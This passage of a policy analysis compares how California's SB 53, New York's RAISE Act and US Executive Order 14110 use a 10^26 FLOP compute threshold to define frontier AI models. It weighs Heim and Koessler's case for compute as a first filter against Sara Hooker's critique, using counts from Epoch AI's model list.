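California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a public collection of AI laws, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must meet all of these conditions:

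- Its developer trained it on a broad data set.
- Its developer designed it for generality of output.
- It can be adapted to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* reports that the version the governor signed in December 2025 covered any "artificial intelligence model" above 10^26 operations. That version also required the training compute to have cost more than $100 million, but it did not require the model to be general-purpose, so it could have covered a very large protein model or recommender. The state replaced the definition in March 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

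The 2023 US Executive Order 14110 is harder to classify. It required reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as broadly applicable models that could seriously threaten security. But until the government set detailed criteria, the order used a technical test that covered "any model" above 10^26 operations. The wording of that test would have included a recommender trained with that much compute, though its developer might have argued that the order was never meant for it.

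At their actual or assumed size, none of the five models in the EU table would be covered by a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, unless Veo 3 used far more compute than anyone has estimated. The executive order would still have covered the protein model, whose training compute would be 200 times the order's lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences.

The next table shows what the generality condition would do if each developer trained a larger version of its model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

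| Larger version of | California's SB 53 and New York's current law | New York's original law | Executive Order 14110's technical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Aramco Metabrain | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| Veo 3 | Unclear | Covered | Covered |
| Imaginary protein model | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Imaginary recommender | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

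The middle column assumes that each training run cost more than $100 million.

Veo's position is less clear in California than in the EU because SB 53 does not list modalities. Google trained Veo on a broad range of video, but it is unclear whether a model designed to produce many kinds of video is designed for "generality of output." SB 53 also has no procedure like the EU's Article 52 for asking a regulator to exempt a model, so a developer would have to decide for itself whether the law covers its model and defend that decision if the state disagreed.

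Companies that adapt someone else's model are less likely to be covered in California, where a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. A law firm that lightly fine-tuned Grok-3 would not qualify, and California needs no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule to exclude it.

### How many models exceed 10^26?

Two of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, Grok-3 and (speculatively) Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, as does the later Grok 4. Grok-3 was the first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data. It came out in February 2025, more than a year after the executive order set that threshold.

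All three models with a published estimate above 10^26 FLOP are general language models. The generality condition therefore excludes none of them, and New York's original law would have covered the same three models as its current one. The video generators have no compute figures, so the data can't entirely rule out a narrow model at this scale.

California's higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP avoids burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, as the legislature intended, but it can also exclude models at the frontier. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the best in the world, used too little compute to be frontier models under California's definition.

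California has a way to correct this. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a rule will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Training compute does well on both criteria, so it may be hard to replace.

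SB 53 requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, including the kinds of output the model supports. People could eventually use these reports to count models above 10^26 FLOP by modality, which the EU's training-data summaries don't make possible for models above 10^25 FLOP.

### First filter or poor predictor?

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter for regulators, who can't examine every model. They accept that a threshold will select some harmless models, as long as crossing it leads to a closer look.

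Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, disagreed in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold chosen today is likely to select the wrong models later. She gave the example of Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023 that Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the 6 × N × D shortcut, Llama 3 8B used about a fifth as much training compute.

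Hooker also pointed out that much of a model's capability comes from outside the main training run. Better data, fine-tuning, access to tools and more time to reason can all improve a model while adding little or nothing to its training compute. Because different modalities need very different amounts of compute, the same FLOP count can mean different things for a language model and a biology model.

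She still wanted regulators to consider compute. She suggested thresholds that move with the distribution of new models, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler also accept that thresholds need updating and that other measures can supplement them. Their disagreement with her is mainly about whether compute, though imperfect, is good enough for choosing which models regulators examine first.

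The answer depends partly on what a rule requires of models above the threshold. The executive order mostly required companies to report information, which is close to the filter Heim and Koessler describe, so covering a harmless protein model would have burdened its developer relatively little. The EU's presumption goes further, imposing the full systemic-risk duties even while the Commission considers the provider's objections. Hooker's criticism therefore matters more for the EU rule, although the generality condition excludes many of the models that would be most obviously misclassified.

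### What a count of models can settle

Epoch AI's list shows how often a compute threshold selects the wrong type of model. If every general language model on the list poses systemic risk and none of the four narrow models does, the threshold would have correctly selected 29 of the 33 models, or 88%. That would be a good result for a first filter, and it supports Heim and Koessler against the complaint that compute rules mainly burden developers of specialised AI.

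If we also assume that overtaken models, those that used less than a tenth of Grok-3's compute, don't pose systemic risk, the threshold would correctly classify only 24% of the 25 models with a compute figure. Only six used at least a tenth as much compute as Grok-3, and all six are general. This supports Hooker's point that fixed thresholds become outdated. The two calculations use almost the same data, but their results differ because they define a mistake differently.

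The list gives each model's type and, for most, an estimate of its compute. It doesn't include whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power company, so neither percentage measures risk. A video generator might do more damage than an old chatbot, but sorting models by type can't show whether it would.

The list also starts at 10^25 FLOP, so it contains no information about dangerous models below that line, which are central to Hooker's argument. For example, DeepSeek-R1 and the DNA model Evo 2 were both trained with less compute than that, so the list can't show whether either is dangerous. Missing a dangerous model is a worse error than wrongly including four narrow ones, because a filter's main purpose is to catch dangerous models, and the wrong inclusions only inconvenience a few large companies.

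Testing the filter properly would mean giving the same safety tests to models above and below 10^25 FLOP. If nearly all the models with dangerous abilities were above that threshold, Heim and Koessler would have a strong case, even if many harmless models were above it too. If many of the dangerous models were below it, Hooker would be right that compute is a poor guide to risk. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Commission has had the power to obtain access to general-purpose models for evaluation since August 2026, so it could run part of this comparison itself. It would need other evidence about narrow biology models.
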